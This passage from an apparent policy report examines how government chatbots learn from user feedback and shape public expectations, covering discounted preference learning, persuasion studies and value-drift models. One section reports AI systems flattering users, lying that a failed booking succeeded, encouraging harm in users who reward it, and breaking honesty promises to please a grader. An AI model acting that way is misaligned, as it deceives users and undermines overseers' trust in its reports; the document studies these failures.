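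### A moving average and its lag

The simplest way to learn from a stream of feedback is a moving average. Suppose an agency wants to know how detailed the public would like its chatbot's answers to be, on a scale from 0 to 1. Each month the system compares its current estimate *m* with the new feedback *y* and moves part of the way towards it:

$$m_{t+1}=m_t+L\,(y_t-m_t)$$

*L* is the learning rate, between 0 and 1. At 0 the system never learns, and at 1 it uses only the latest month's feedback. With *L* = 0.2, the newest month has a weight of 20%, the one before it 16%, the one before that 12.8%, and so on.

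Now suppose the public's wishes drift steadily by *v* a month, and ignore random error for the moment. If the system is behind by a gap *g*, the update closes *Lg* of it and the public then moves on by *v*. The gap grows or shrinks until these amounts are equal:

$$Lg=v\quad\Rightarrow\quad g=\frac{v}{L}$$

Real feedback also contains noise. People give inconsistent answers, as Keswani and colleagues found with kidneys, and different people respond each month. If the noise is independent from month to month, with standard deviation σ, each update shrinks the old error in the estimate to (1 − *L*) of its size and adds *L* times the new noise. Once the variance *V* has settled, it must satisfy:

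$$V=(1-L)^2V+L^2\sigma^2\quad\Rightarrow\quad V=\frac{L}{2-L}\,\sigma^2$$

A high learning rate reduces the lag but lets in more noise. Adding the squared lag to the variance gives the average squared error:

$$\left(\frac{v}{L}\right)^2+\frac{L}{2-L}\,\sigma^2$$

With *v* = 0.01 and σ = 0.2, the results are:

| Learning rate *L* | Lag | Standard deviation from noise | Typical error (both combined) |
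|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.03 | 0.20 |
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.08 |
| 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The error is smallest where *v*²/*L*³ = σ²/(2 − *L*)², which here gives an *L* of almost exactly 0.2. Even at this setting, the system is five months behind the public. The agency doesn't have to find the optimum precisely, since any *L* from 0.15 to 0.3 keeps the typical error no more than a tenth above the minimum.

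Collecting four times as many ratings would halve the noise. The best learning rate would then be about 0.31, and the typical error would fall from 0.083 to 0.054. But neither adjusting the learning rate nor collecting more ratings removes selection bias. If the people who respond want answers 0.15 more detailed than the public does, the system will learn the respondents' preference.

The formulas also assume that drift is steady and that each month's noise is independent. Three months after a sudden shift, a system with *L* = 0.2 has covered only about half the distance. And when a news story affects everyone's answers for several months, the errors don't cancel out, so the estimate is less reliable than the formula implies.

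### Teaching a language model to discount old choices

The same idea works for training language models. Direct preference optimisation trains a language model without a separate reward model. It uses pairs of answers that people have compared, and makes the model more likely to write the answers they preferred. In its ordinary form, it gives a comparison from five years ago as much weight as one from yesterday.

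Son, Bankes and colleagues (2024), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, added a discount for age. At time *T*, training minimises:

$$\text{loss}=-\sum_i\gamma^{\,T-t_i-1}\log P_i$$

*P<sub>i</sub>* is the probability that the model assigns to the choice a person made at time *t<sub>i</sub>*. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. When γ is 0.95, a comparison loses half its weight about every 14 time steps.

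Discounting older comparisons largely solves the problem of pooling them with newer ones. If support for short answers over long ones falls from 73% to 27% halfway through 100 steps, a discount factor (γ) of 0.95 per step gives the comparisons made after the change 93% of the weight. The estimated support is then 30%, whereas weighting all comparisons equally gives 50%.

Son and colleagues tested the method on a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters. They simulated a sudden change by labelling the older comparisons with one reward model and the newer ones with another. When the change was large and recent, discounting predicted current preferences up to about 20 percentage points more accurately than ordinary training. To simulate gradual change, they blended survey answers from the United States step by step into those from Germany, Japan or Brazil. Discounting scored above 60%, compared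 with about 55% for methods that ignored time. Writing the date into each prompt barely helped. When preferences didn't change, discounting performed as well as ordinary training.

The analysis splits the error into a learning part, caused by limited data, and a tracking part, caused by drift. These resemble the noise and lag in the moving average. More drift calls for a smaller γ. Drift also makes data less useful. If total drift stays the same, halving the guaranteed error takes about 16 times as many comparisons, whereas standard methods for fixed preferences need about 4 times as many.

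A single discount makes the system forget everything at the same rate, including what is still true. Someone who starts wanting longer answers probably still wants them to be accurate. *PEARL* (Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy, 2026) describes a system that forgets selectively. A small model predicts how a user will rate each available answer and tracks how certain it is about different features of answers. When a prediction is worse than usual for that user, based on a moving average of past errors with a learning rate of 0.7, the system lowers its certainty about only the features involved. It then tries some answers it is uncertain about to find out what the user wants now.

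PEARL's evaluation used 1,500 people's ratings of answers from 21 language models, with simulated changes in preference. When preferences drifted moderately, PEARL scored 4 points higher than a system that always picked the answer it currently rated best, and 3 to 10 points higher than methods that forget everything at the same rate. When preferences were stable, PEARL did about as well as the system that always picked its current best answer.

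Selective forgetting is attractive for a public service because the language model itself stays unchanged, so staff can inspect or switch off the part that learns. However, PEARL learns by experimenting on users. Experimenting with the length of an answer is acceptable, but a benefits office can't give some claimants a decision it thinks is probably wrong in order to see how they react.

Other work from 2025 and 2026 shows why learning from a stream of feedback is still difficult. *PREFER* (2026), a system that summarises product reviews for individual users, adapted when a simulated user's interests shifted from one topic to another, but it lagged because it received each reaction only after producing the summary. The version that chose some of its material at random recovered better, because it kept showing the user topics it would otherwise have dropped. *Pref-GUIDE* (2025) addresses drift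 in the ratings themselves, as people become stricter or more generous about the same performance during a session. It compares only ratings given close together and ignores differences smaller than 5% of the scale. An agency could do the same to avoid mistaking stricter ratings for a change in what people want.

General-purpose models also tend to rely on outdated information. *HorizonBench* (2026) asked 25 models 4,245 questions about users' preferences, and every model did worse on preferences that had changed, though the average gap was only 2.7 points. When the models were wrong, they picked the user's old preference 29% of the time, slightly more than the 25% that random errors would produce. *Overcoming State Inertia* (2025) tries to correct this by training models to give recent parts of a conversation more weight.

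Feedback may also contain too little information about values. *Value Drifts* (2025) found that training on standard sets of preference comparisons barely changed the stances a model had learned in earlier training, because the two answers in each pair usually expressed similar values. As with the jury of reward models, people can choose only between the answers they are shown, so somebody has to write answers that take the opposing position and include them in the comparisons.

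### When a system learns to win approval

Even accurate ratings can make a system worse if people like answers that are bad for them. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and the model became noticeably sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including a new training reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that, together, the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The ratings probably amplified the problem because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

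OpenAI's tests didn't catch this. The new version did well on standard evaluations, and a small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. OpenAI had trained the model partly on approval and was, in effect, also using approval to check the result. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy and released the model because the figures were positive.

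In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. This should discourage flattery that people soon tire of. But as the example of Bob and the conspiracy theories showed, a system that plans further ahead can also gain by slowly changing what satisfies people.

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) had already shown a more extreme version of this failure in a simulation. The researchers repeatedly trained small language models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one scenario, users gave a chatbot bad ratings when it admitted that its booking tool had failed, so it learned to claim that the booking had gone through. In another, a chatbot acting as a therapist learned to encourage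 drug use and violence in users who welcomed such answers. When only 2% of users rewarded these answers, the chatbot learned to recognise those users from descriptions of their character and behaved well with everybody else.

Standard tests for flattery and toxic language mostly missed the change. Adding safety training data helped little, even when it made up three quarters of the total. Having a second model remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better, but it made some of the bad behaviour subtler. For example, the booking chatbot stopped lying and began to talk users out of travelling.

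These were small models by today's standards, and the researchers designed the scenarios to reward bad behaviour. Later evidence from real users shows a milder effect in the same direction. *Who's in Charge?* analysed more than 500,000 conversations that Claude users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. It looked for signs that a conversation could distort a user's beliefs, or lead them to leave a moral judgement or personal decision to the AI. It found that conversations with moderate or severe signs got a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average.

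Users gave ratings well below average when the conversation showed that they had already acted on Claude's words, often because they regretted doing so. Users who had adopted false beliefs still gave above-average ratings, presumably because they hadn't noticed. Ratings can therefore reveal harm, but they may reward it when users don't recognise it.

The effect also depends on how developers use the ratings. In a separate test with 360 artificial prompts, the researchers used a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers to choose among up to 32 candidates. The share of harmful answers changed little. A reward model built on broader standards therefore seems safer than relying on raw approval, but it didn't discourage the problem.

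An AI system scored by an automated grader instead of users still has an incentive to please the grader. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of a training run that included no safety training. A model that aims to do what its developers intend and one that aims for a high score behave identically as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour. To tell them apart, the researchers changed what the model believed about the grader.

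Researchers trained one copy of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles, in which OpenAI's grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership valued honesty. They trained a second copy on documents with these preferences reversed. Both copies then had to choose between keeping a promise of honesty to a supervisor and breaking it to complete a coding task. For a version of the model from late in training, the copy taught that the grader rewarded completion broke the promise 87% of the time, compared with 9% for the copy taught that it rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%.

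In a broader set of coding tests, the tendency to side with the grader over users or developers also rose during training. The evidence covers mainly coding, the training didn't use ratings from the public, and the invented documents could have favoured the grader in some way the researchers didn't notice. The result still matters for an agency that trains its chatbot on automatic scores, because the chatbot could learn to do whatever it predicts will score well. The agency should keep some tests and human reviews entirely out of training so that it can check independently whether this has happened.

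### How GOV.UK Chat's team uses feedback

The team behind GOV.UK Chat also learns from users, but people decide what each piece of feedback means. During the web pilot, the Government Digital Service (GDS) combined its survey with evidence that didn't depend on users giving an opinion. Staff scored 419 conversations by hand, traced 4,764 users' paths through the service, and watched 99 people attempt timed tasks. Fifteen people kept a diary of their use for a week. In the later app pilot, the team reviewed the answers to 1,338 questions.

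Reviewers who read conversations can find problems that users never reported through ratings. In the web pilot, the team noticed that some people got no answer because their questions were ambiguous, so GDS had the chatbot ask them what they meant. An automatic updater might instead have learned from bad ratings to guess what users meant, at the risk of being wrong. The chatbot now answers 88% of the questions within its scope.

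The team also found that some people wanted to talk to an adviser who could see their personal details. GDS is working on a way to pass users to a department's support staff, rather than loosening the chatbot's filter for personal data.

Each new version should do better on at least one of the team's six criteria without doing worse on any other. The Government Digital Service also rules out quick fixes for particular questions, because every improvement has to work across all the topics GOV.UK covers. Once a version is live, software monitors it continuously and flags possible problems for people to review.

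This process takes months and depends on the judgement of a small team. Reviewers who believe that a government chatbot shouldn't give advice may classify a thousand requests for advice as out of scope, even though those requests could be evidence of a new expectation. Publishing the most common refused requests would let outsiders question that classification. But human review prevents the two failures that matter most here. A burst of ratings from an unusual group can't change the system on its own, and the chatbot can't raise its own score by flattering people.

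### Where fast feedback is worth having

Fast correction matters most when harm appears quickly and grows with every day of delay. OpenAI finished releasing the GPT-4o update on Friday 25 April 2025. By Sunday, early usage and user feedback had made clear a problem that user ratings had helped to cause. That night the company changed the model's instructions to reduce the problem, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

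Formal complaints are far slower. PHSO's December 2025 briefing, *Demand across the public service ombudsman landscape*, reports average waits for an initial assessment of 67 days at PHSO, about 35 at LGSCO and 25 at the Scottish ombudsman. A detailed investigation by PHSO takes 19.5 months on average, and a complaint about a government department has to go through a member of parliament first. If a faulty update produces 500 wrong benefit decisions a week, an agency that finds the fault after 19.5 months has about 42,000 decisions to correct, compared with 500 if it finds the fault after one week.

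Large faults are also easy to detect in fast signals. Suppose an office sends 1,000 letters a day and 2% of recipients normally ring to report a problem. It would average 20 calls a day, with a standard deviation of about 4.4 from chance alone. If a bad update doubled the rate, about 40 people would ring, which is more than four standard deviations above normal. The office could detect this from a single day's letters, even if the callers don't represent all recipients, because it is comparing them with similar callers on earlier days.

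Such a signal is a good reason to pause an update, restore the previous version or send cases to staff, because the agency can reverse any of these steps if the alarm is false. It is a much weaker reason to change the system's goals. A jump in calls might come from a software error, a news report or a correct decision that people dislike, and someone has to examine the cases to find out which.

Automatic learning is reasonable for small matters that users can judge and easily change back, such as whether answers start with a summary. It is a poor way to decide who qualifies for a benefit, how much evidence a claimant must provide or when a person can ask for a hearing. Users' feedback should still influence those rules, but through a consultation or a change in the law, where people who never gave feedback also have a say.

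A warning is useful only if somebody has to act on it. Robodebt continued for years despite repeated defeats at the tribunal. An agency can reduce this risk by setting a threshold in advance, such as twice the normal rate of successful appeals. Once the rate reaches that threshold, the agency must stop issuing automated decisions until someone outside the team has reviewed the cases.

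## Evidence that systems change what people believe and expect

Suppose a government chatbot answers millions of questions about benefits. Some users might come away thinking benefits are too generous. Claimants who always wait three weeks for a decision might come to think that three weeks is all the office owes them. And people might get so used to asking software instead of an official that they no longer see the use of software as a choice someone made.

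Researchers have tested the first effect in large randomised experiments. The other two matter more to a public service, because they change the standard by which people judge it, but the evidence for them is less direct.

### Writing with an opinionated assistant

In an early experiment, reported in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote unaided. The rest saw text suggested by GPT-3, a language model from before ChatGPT. The researchers had instructed the model to argue for one side.

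In a survey afterwards, 45% of those who had written with the favourable model said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written alone. The effect was 0.22 standard deviations for the favourable model and 0.19 for the critical one, both small by the usual conventions. Participants wrote an average of 63% of their sentences without accepting any suggestion, so laziness doesn't explain the effect. Few noticed the slant, and even when the model contradicted their own view, only 30% said its suggestions were unbalanced. Jakesch and colleagues did not contact participants again, so it is not known how long the change lasted.

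Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues ran two further experiments with 2,582 people, described in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*. Dolan (2026), in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*, reports that opinions in the first experiment moved by nearly half a point on a five-point scale. About 30% of participants accepted none of the suggested words, but their opinions moved too. Reading the same arguments as a list had a weaker effect. In the second experiment, the researchers had recorded people's opinions weeks earlier, and found that individuals moved towards the model's side while the control group's opinions did not change. Warning people about the bias before or after they wrote made no difference. These experiments also measured only short-term effects.

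An assistant can also change how an opinion comes across to readers. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026), 2,939 people wrote paragraphs about political issues, both alone and with AI. Separate readers then rated the paragraphs without knowing which ones involved AI. In the main study, writers seemed more extreme (by 4.5 points out of 100), more confident (by 7.8) and slightly less angry (by 3.7) with AI help than when they wrote alone. They could freely edit the AI's text but did so only 23% of the time, and in 63% of cases they preferred the AI's text to their own.

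An agency may read complaints or consultation responses to find out what people expect. If half of them come from people using AI, the agency may conclude that the public holds firmer views than it does. It may also underestimate the range of views, because the AI-assisted paragraphs resembled one another more closely on 22 of the 29 qualities that readers rated. The AI also removed much of the writers' apparent doubt, which is useful information in a consultation. Writers who seemed unsure gained about 18 points in apparent confidence, while those who already seemed confident gained about 3.

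### Conversations that persuade

The largest persuasion experiments tested models instructed to change people's minds. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 British adults talked to one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. Instructing the models to provide facts and evidence worked best, moving opinions by 10.6 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 8.3 when they were simply told to be persuasive. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point. The techniques that made the models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

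Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI with skilled persuaders, including world champion debaters and professional fundraisers. Across 18,978 conversations, AI was more persuasive than every group. The debaters moved opinions by 8.3 points, and AI moved them by 4.6 points more. AI's advantage over debaters who had trained against it disappeared when it had to write at human length and speed, which cut checkable claims per conversation from about 37 to about 12.

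How long these effects last is more important for a service that runs for years:

| Outcome | Soon after the conversation | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Opinions after talking to GPT-4o (2025 experiments) | Full effect | 36–42% of the effect remained after a month |
| Opinions after talking to AI (2026 experiments) | 12.9 points | 1.9 points after 5 to 10 months |
| Opinions after talking to a human persuader (2026) | 7.3 points | 0.4 points, which could be chance |
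| Donations to charity after talking to AI (2026) | 21 pence more out of £1 | No detectable effect after about 4.5 months |

Most of the change seems to disappear quickly, but a little of it lasts. If the effects faded at a constant rate, with 40% surviving each month, almost nothing would remain after ten months, yet the 2026 follow-up still found about 14% of the original effect. The comparison is rough because the two sets of experiments used different models and issues.

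A smaller experiment, *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), found that a chatbot's influence on moral judgements was still detectable after two weeks. Only about 50 people took part, and the two-week result barely reached statistical significance after the researchers removed two outliers. The follow-ups by Hackenburg and colleagues are much better evidence.

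A lasting effect of 1.9 points from one conversation would hardly matter to a benefits office. But people use public services repeatedly, and these experiments don't show whether the effects of many conversations add up. Ten conversations would move opinion by 19 points if the effects added up fully, but by far less if later conversations only renewed the effect of the first.

Government chatbots also differ from the ones in these experiments because nobody instructs them to argue. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 89.5% of users' messages on political subjects were requests for practical help with finding information, writing or processing documents. Someone who wants help with a tax form gives the system fewer chances to change their politics than someone who has agreed to a debate.

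*AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025) reports on 2,004 people who looked at mock search results on publicly debated issues. Those who saw an AI summary moved towards its position in their attitudes, intentions and policy support. Putting the summary at the top of the page, rather than in the middle, strengthened the effect on attitudes but not on intentions or policy support. A public information service could therefore influence opinion through its choice and placement of information, without arguing for anything.

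In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, almost everyone who saw an "AI" label believed it, but the messages remained about as persuasive. They moved opinions by 9.74 points on average, and the difference between the AI and human labels was small enough to be chance. Information about a chatbot's motives or loyalties seems to matter more. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), an experiment with 1,500 people, found that a chatbot was less persuasive when people knew it was trying to persuade them. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* found the same when Americans read that ChatGPT's training data favoured the party they opposed. If a public service gave warnings like these, they could also make people distrust correct guidance.

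Persuasion can also change what people do without changing their stated opinions to match. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found sizeable effects on political behaviour, but according to Hackenburg and colleagues these can be unrelated to effects on attitudes. A survey might therefore show no change in claimants' views on appeals even though fewer of them were appealing.

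### What people think a service owes them

Political scientists have studied for decades how public programmes change the people who use them, an effect they call policy feedback. Paul Pierson, who helped establish the idea in the 1990s, distinguished two kinds. Programmes give people money, time or other resources that affect what they can do politically, and they also affect how people understand government and their own place in it. The second kind is closer to public expectations.

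Soss (1999), in *Lessons of Welfare*, argued that welfare claimants treat their dealings with an agency as evidence of how government works in general. He compared two American programmes. In the first, which paid cash to poor families with children, caseworkers had a lot of power over claimants' lives, and many claimants concluded that speaking up was pointless or even risky. Claimants in the second, an insurance programme for disabled workers, were more likely to find that the agency responded to their requests. Parents on the first programme had a more hopeful view if their children also attended Head Start, a preschool programme that involves parents in its decisions.

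The programmes may not have caused these differences. *Electoral Effects of Social Policy* notes that researchers have struggled to separate a programme's effects from differences that already existed between its claimants. A poor single parent and a former worker with a disability may well have had different experiences of government before either claimed anything. The Head Start comparison helps a little because it is between people on the same programme, but parents who sign up for Head Start may have been more confident to begin with.

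All of this research concerns programmes run by people. An automated benefits office could have a similar effect, in a direction that depends on its design. Claimants wouldn't face staff who lose their temper or threaten them, which might make them readier to challenge a decision. But if every challenge leads back to the same form, they may learn that challenging is useless. An office that relied on continual feedback would then receive less of it from them.

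Learning that complaints don't work is different from deciding that one has no right to complain. Soss mainly documents the first, which is a prediction. Research on past performance bears more directly on whether poor treatment also lowers the standard people think a service should meet. Oliver James's 2011 study of English local government, *Managing Citizens' Expectations of Public Service Performance*, separated what residents thought performance would be from what they thought it should be. Information about past performance affected the predictions more clearly than the standards. This is somewhat reassuring, since it suggests that people can hear that a service is poor and still believe they deserve a better one. But information in a survey is a much weaker influence than ten years of using the service.

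Direct experience can quickly change people's expectations. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments in which people said whether they would rather discuss an emotional experience with an AI or a stranger, then had a five-minute text conversation with one or the other, assigned at random. Talking to the AI raised people's opinion of how much support it could offer. Afterwards, those who had wanted a human rated the AI's support as highly as those who had wanted the AI had rated it beforehand. But people who had wanted a human and got one received less support than they had expected.

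Their choices changed as well. Afterwards, 70% of those who had talked to the AI said they would choose an AI next time, compared with 46% of those who had talked to a person. The shift also occurred among people who had originally wanted a human. A benefits office that moved claimants to software against their wishes might therefore find more of them willing to use it again. That would be some evidence of the software's quality, but not evidence that claimants had stopped thinking they should be able to reach a caseworker.

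### Getting used to a system

Normalisation takes time, so trials in which people use AI repeatedly are more informative than single conversations. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports one trial in which 2,028 British adults talked to an AI for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks, and another in which 1,506 people did so only once. The researchers adjusted the model's internal calculations to make it friendlier and more personal for some participants and more distant for others.

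The friendlier versions were at first 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale, but after 20 sessions the gap had shrunk to 4. People's wish for AI companionship moved in the opposite direction. After a month, those with a friendlier version were about 6 points more interested in seeking it in future than those with a more distant one, and about 5 points more inclined to believe that AI is really conscious. Among people who had only one conversation, neither difference was distinguishable from zero a month later.

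Repetition therefore seems to matter, although the researchers did not randomly assign people to the two trials. Satisfaction may also be a poor measure of whether people have accepted a system, since about 23% of participants in the month-long trial came to want the AI more while liking it less. People could similarly come to depend on a public service that they found worse every year.

Shi and colleagues report a second month-long trial, run with OpenAI, in which 981 people talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. The share who would choose AI for discussing personal matters rose from 25% to 32%, and the share who would choose a human fell from 82% to 77% (people could choose both). Every group used AI, so the trial can't show how preferences would have changed without it. But the researchers assigned the topics at random, and these made a large difference:

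| Assigned topic | Would choose AI for personal matters, before | After 28 days |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% | 43.2% |
| Anything the user liked | 24.9% | 34.4% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% | 19.0% |

In the last row, which is the closest to a service like GOV.UK Chat, a month of impersonal questions did not make people keener to discuss their private lives with AI. This doesn't rule out a narrower change, in which people get used to asking software about tax or benefits. A service that began to ask claimants about their health, debts or family problems would be closer to the first row. And the trial recorded what people said they would choose, which may differ from whom they actually turn to.

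None of these trials followed a public deployment, such as police use of facial recognition or a switch to automated benefit decisions. They measured interest in chatbots among people who had agreed to use one, whereas people who walk past a police camera or claim a benefit have usually not agreed to the system's use. Records of real conversations would be more realistic, but *Long-term Measurements* (2026) points out that they are not designed to show what caused a change.

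An older public system shows how far attitudes can move after a launch. Stockholm introduced a congestion charge as a trial in January 2006, using cameras that read number plates so that a computer could bill drivers. *The Stockholm Congestion Charges* (2014), by the transport researcher Jonas Eliasson, reports that only about a third of residents were in favour shortly before the trial. In a referendum that September, just over half of the city's voters chose to keep the charge, and by 2011 about 70% supported it.

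Familiarity was probably not the only reason support rose. Traffic into the centre had fallen by about a fifth, so residents had learned that the charge worked, and many found that it cost them less than they had feared. Some may also have stopped objecting to something they could no longer prevent. The figures can't separate these reasons, and only the charge's success and its lower-than-feared cost are good grounds for treating the higher support as a new standard. Acceptance doesn't always grow. In the British surveys, concern about police facial recognition increased between 2022 and 2024, although those surveys did not compare places with and without the cameras.

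### Setting expectations on purpose

The Government Digital Service openly tries to influence what users expect of GOV.UK Chat. Its August 2026 account of the design describes the app's three opening screens and a visual style meant not to overstate what the chatbot can do. Users had said that it seemed more capable than they had expected from a government chatbot, so at least some of them had started with low expectations and raised them through use.

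One of the app's opening screens warns people that the chatbot makes mistakes. Such a warning is honest when it is true and people can act on it. Every answer links to the guidance behind it, so users can check, but many may not. In experiments by Röttger and colleagues, people who had to acknowledge a warning about AI's distortions were no more likely to edit its text than people who saw no warning. That result may not apply here, because checking a benefit rule is a different task with higher stakes. If it does apply, the warning would mainly shift the blame for an error from the department to the user.

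Lower expectations can also make a service look better than it is. In a common model of satisfaction with public services, people compare the performance they experience with what they had predicted:

$$\text{satisfaction} \approx \text{experienced performance} - \text{predicted performance}$$

Suppose users predict that 95% of a chatbot's answers will be right and find that 90% are. They are disappointed because the chatbot falls 5 points short of their prediction. If the opening screens lower that prediction to 85%, the same chatbot exceeds it by 5 points. There is nothing wrong with correcting a prediction that was too high. The standard falls only if the agency treats the happier users as proof that 90% is good enough, or if users begin to think that one wrong answer in ten is all they can ask of a government. An agency can guard against the first problem by setting its accuracy target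 independently of user satisfaction.

The wording also matters. "AI can make mistakes" describes a limit of the technology, but "This chatbot doesn't give advice" describes a decision that the government could change. Users who mistake that decision for a technical limit have no reason to object. It would be more honest to say that the government has chosen not to offer advice through the chatbot, and to tell people where they can get it. A warning about errors could likewise explain how to put things right if a wrong answer costs someone money, so that users know the department still owes them correct information.

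GDS could find out which effect its screens have by showing them to a random half of new users, then asking all new users how often they expect the chatbot to be right and how often they think a government chatbot should be right. If those who saw the screens give lower answers only to the first question, the screens have informed them. If they give lower answers to the second question too, the screens have also reduced what they think they are owed.

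## Mathematical models of a system and a public that change each other

Experiments on individuals rarely follow people for more than a few months, but a public service may run for ten years. In that time, the system can change what people expect, the agency can update the system to match, and the updated system can influence people again. Nobody can run a ten-year trial before deciding whether to deploy a service, so researchers study this loop with equations and simulations. These can show when a small influence grows and when it fades, but they can't forecast what will happen to a particular service.

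### A person, an assistant and changing circumstances

In *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero of Google DeepMind model a society in which everyone has a personal AI assistant. *V* stands for a person's values, *M* for the assistant's estimate of them, which it acts on, and *E* for the values that would suit current circumstances. The simulations use 60 dimensions of value, but one is enough to follow the argument. It could be how much someone wants a human to decide their benefit claim, on a scale from −1 to 1.

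Two equations describe how the person and the assistant change:

$$\frac{dV}{dt}=\alpha(M-V)+w(E-V)$$

$$\frac{dM}{dt}=\lambda(V-M)$$

A person's values move towards the assistant's estimate of them at a rate set by the assistant's influence, α, and towards current circumstances at a rate set by how fast people learn from experience, *w*. The estimate moves towards the person's values at the assistant's learning rate, λ. Because the estimate is a moving average of the person's past values, the assistant keeps pulling people back towards values they used to hold.

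Suppose circumstances change at a steady speed *v*. Eventually the person and the assistant both move at that speed too, each a fixed distance behind. Setting the second equation equal to *v* gives the assistant's distance behind the person:

$$V-M=\frac{v}{\lambda}$$

Putting this into the first equation gives the person's distance behind circumstances:

$$v=-\frac{\alpha v}{\lambda}+w(E-V)\quad\Rightarrow\quad E-V=\frac{v}{w}\left(1+\frac{\alpha}{\lambda}\right)$$

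The default values are 0.1 for the assistant's influence (α), 0.1 for its learning rate, 0.05 for the person's learning rate and 0.002 per time step for drift. With these values, the person lags behind circumstances by 0.08, or 40 time steps. Without the assistant (α = 0), the lag is half that, at 0.04, or 20 time steps.

| Influence α | Assistant's learning rate λ | Person's lag behind circumstances | Assistant's lag behind the person |
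|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no assistant) | – | 0.04 | – |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.048 | 0.004 |
| 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.02 |

The last column matters most to an agency that judges its system by comparing it with users' current opinions. When the influence quadruples from 0.1 to 0.4, the person falls much further behind, but the gap between person and assistant stays at 0.02. The agency therefore cannot tell from close agreement between the system and its users how much the system is holding them back.

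The researchers prove that, under steady drift, people and assistants always do worse as influence increases. This follows from the assumption that the assistant can draw only on a person's past values. A real service can also help people catch up by telling them something new, such as that they have a right to appeal, but the basic equations have no term for this.

An extension of the model covers the opposite case, in which people see their circumstances partly through the assistant. If the assistant's out-of-date picture makes up half of what they learn from, the default lag rises from 0.08 to 0.18. GOV.UK Chat answers from current guidance, so it is less exposed to this problem on points of law than on what people should expect from government, which no guidance page keeps up to date.

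### After a sudden change

Circumstances can also change suddenly, for example after a scandal or a technical breakthrough. In one set of simulations, the researchers moved *E* by 0.8 and counted the steps until people's average fit with their circumstances returned to 90% of its earlier level. Recovery took longer when influence was stronger. It slowed most sharply when influence was above 0.25 and the assistant's learning rate was below 0.1.

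The delay follows from the two equations. Just after the jump, people begin to adapt, but the assistant's estimate is still at its old value. With the default values and no further drift, a person takes about 98 steps to cover nine tenths of the distance, compared with 46 without the assistant. If influence is 0.5, it takes about 290 steps.

In a demonstration with a larger jump of 1.5, a population with an influence of 0.5 seemed to be stuck for the rest of a 150-step run. The researchers also prove that any such disturbance eventually dies out in their basic model, so the population wasn't stuck forever. But if each step were a month, 290 steps would be 24 years, which is longer than most public systems last.

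People in the model also have little reason to stop using an assistant that is out of date. The probability that they use it depends only on the distance *d* between their own values and its estimate:

$$P(\text{use})=e^{-5d^2}$$

Immediately after a jump, the person and the assistant still agree, so *d* is close to zero and use is close to 100%, even though both are wrong about the new circumstances. The researchers call this a trust trap. Flattery makes it worse by hiding disagreement. When *d* is 0.5, a person would normally use the assistant 29% of the time. If flattery cancels 80% of the exponent, this rises to 78%.

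A public service could fall into a similar trap while satisfaction scores are good and complaints are few. Its usage figures would be even less informative, since a claimant who stops trusting the benefits office usually can't take their claim elsewhere.

### When institutions follow opinion

So far, circumstances have changed at their own pace whatever people thought. But in a democracy, laws and institutions are part of people's circumstances, and they respond to public opinion. The researchers add this with a third equation:

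$$\frac{dE}{dt}=u+\kappa(\bar V-E)$$

Here *u* is the rate of change that comes from outside, for example from new technology. κ is institutional responsiveness, or how strongly institutions move towards the public's average values, $\bar V$. Once everything moves at a common speed, that speed is:

$$v=\frac{u}{1+\dfrac{\kappa}{w}\left(1+\dfrac{\alpha}{\lambda}\right)}$$

Suppose responsiveness is 0.05, the same as the rate of human learning. Without the assistant's influence, the denominator is 2 and society changes at half the outside rate. With the default influence, the denominator is 3 and society changes at a third of the outside rate. The assistant slows change in people, so the institutions that respond to them also change more slowly, and people then have less new experience to learn from.

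Legislative anchoring could close this loop completely. A benefits system might make claimants slower to demand explanations. Legislators might then see no demand for a law requiring explanations, so the agency would have no legal change to build into the system.

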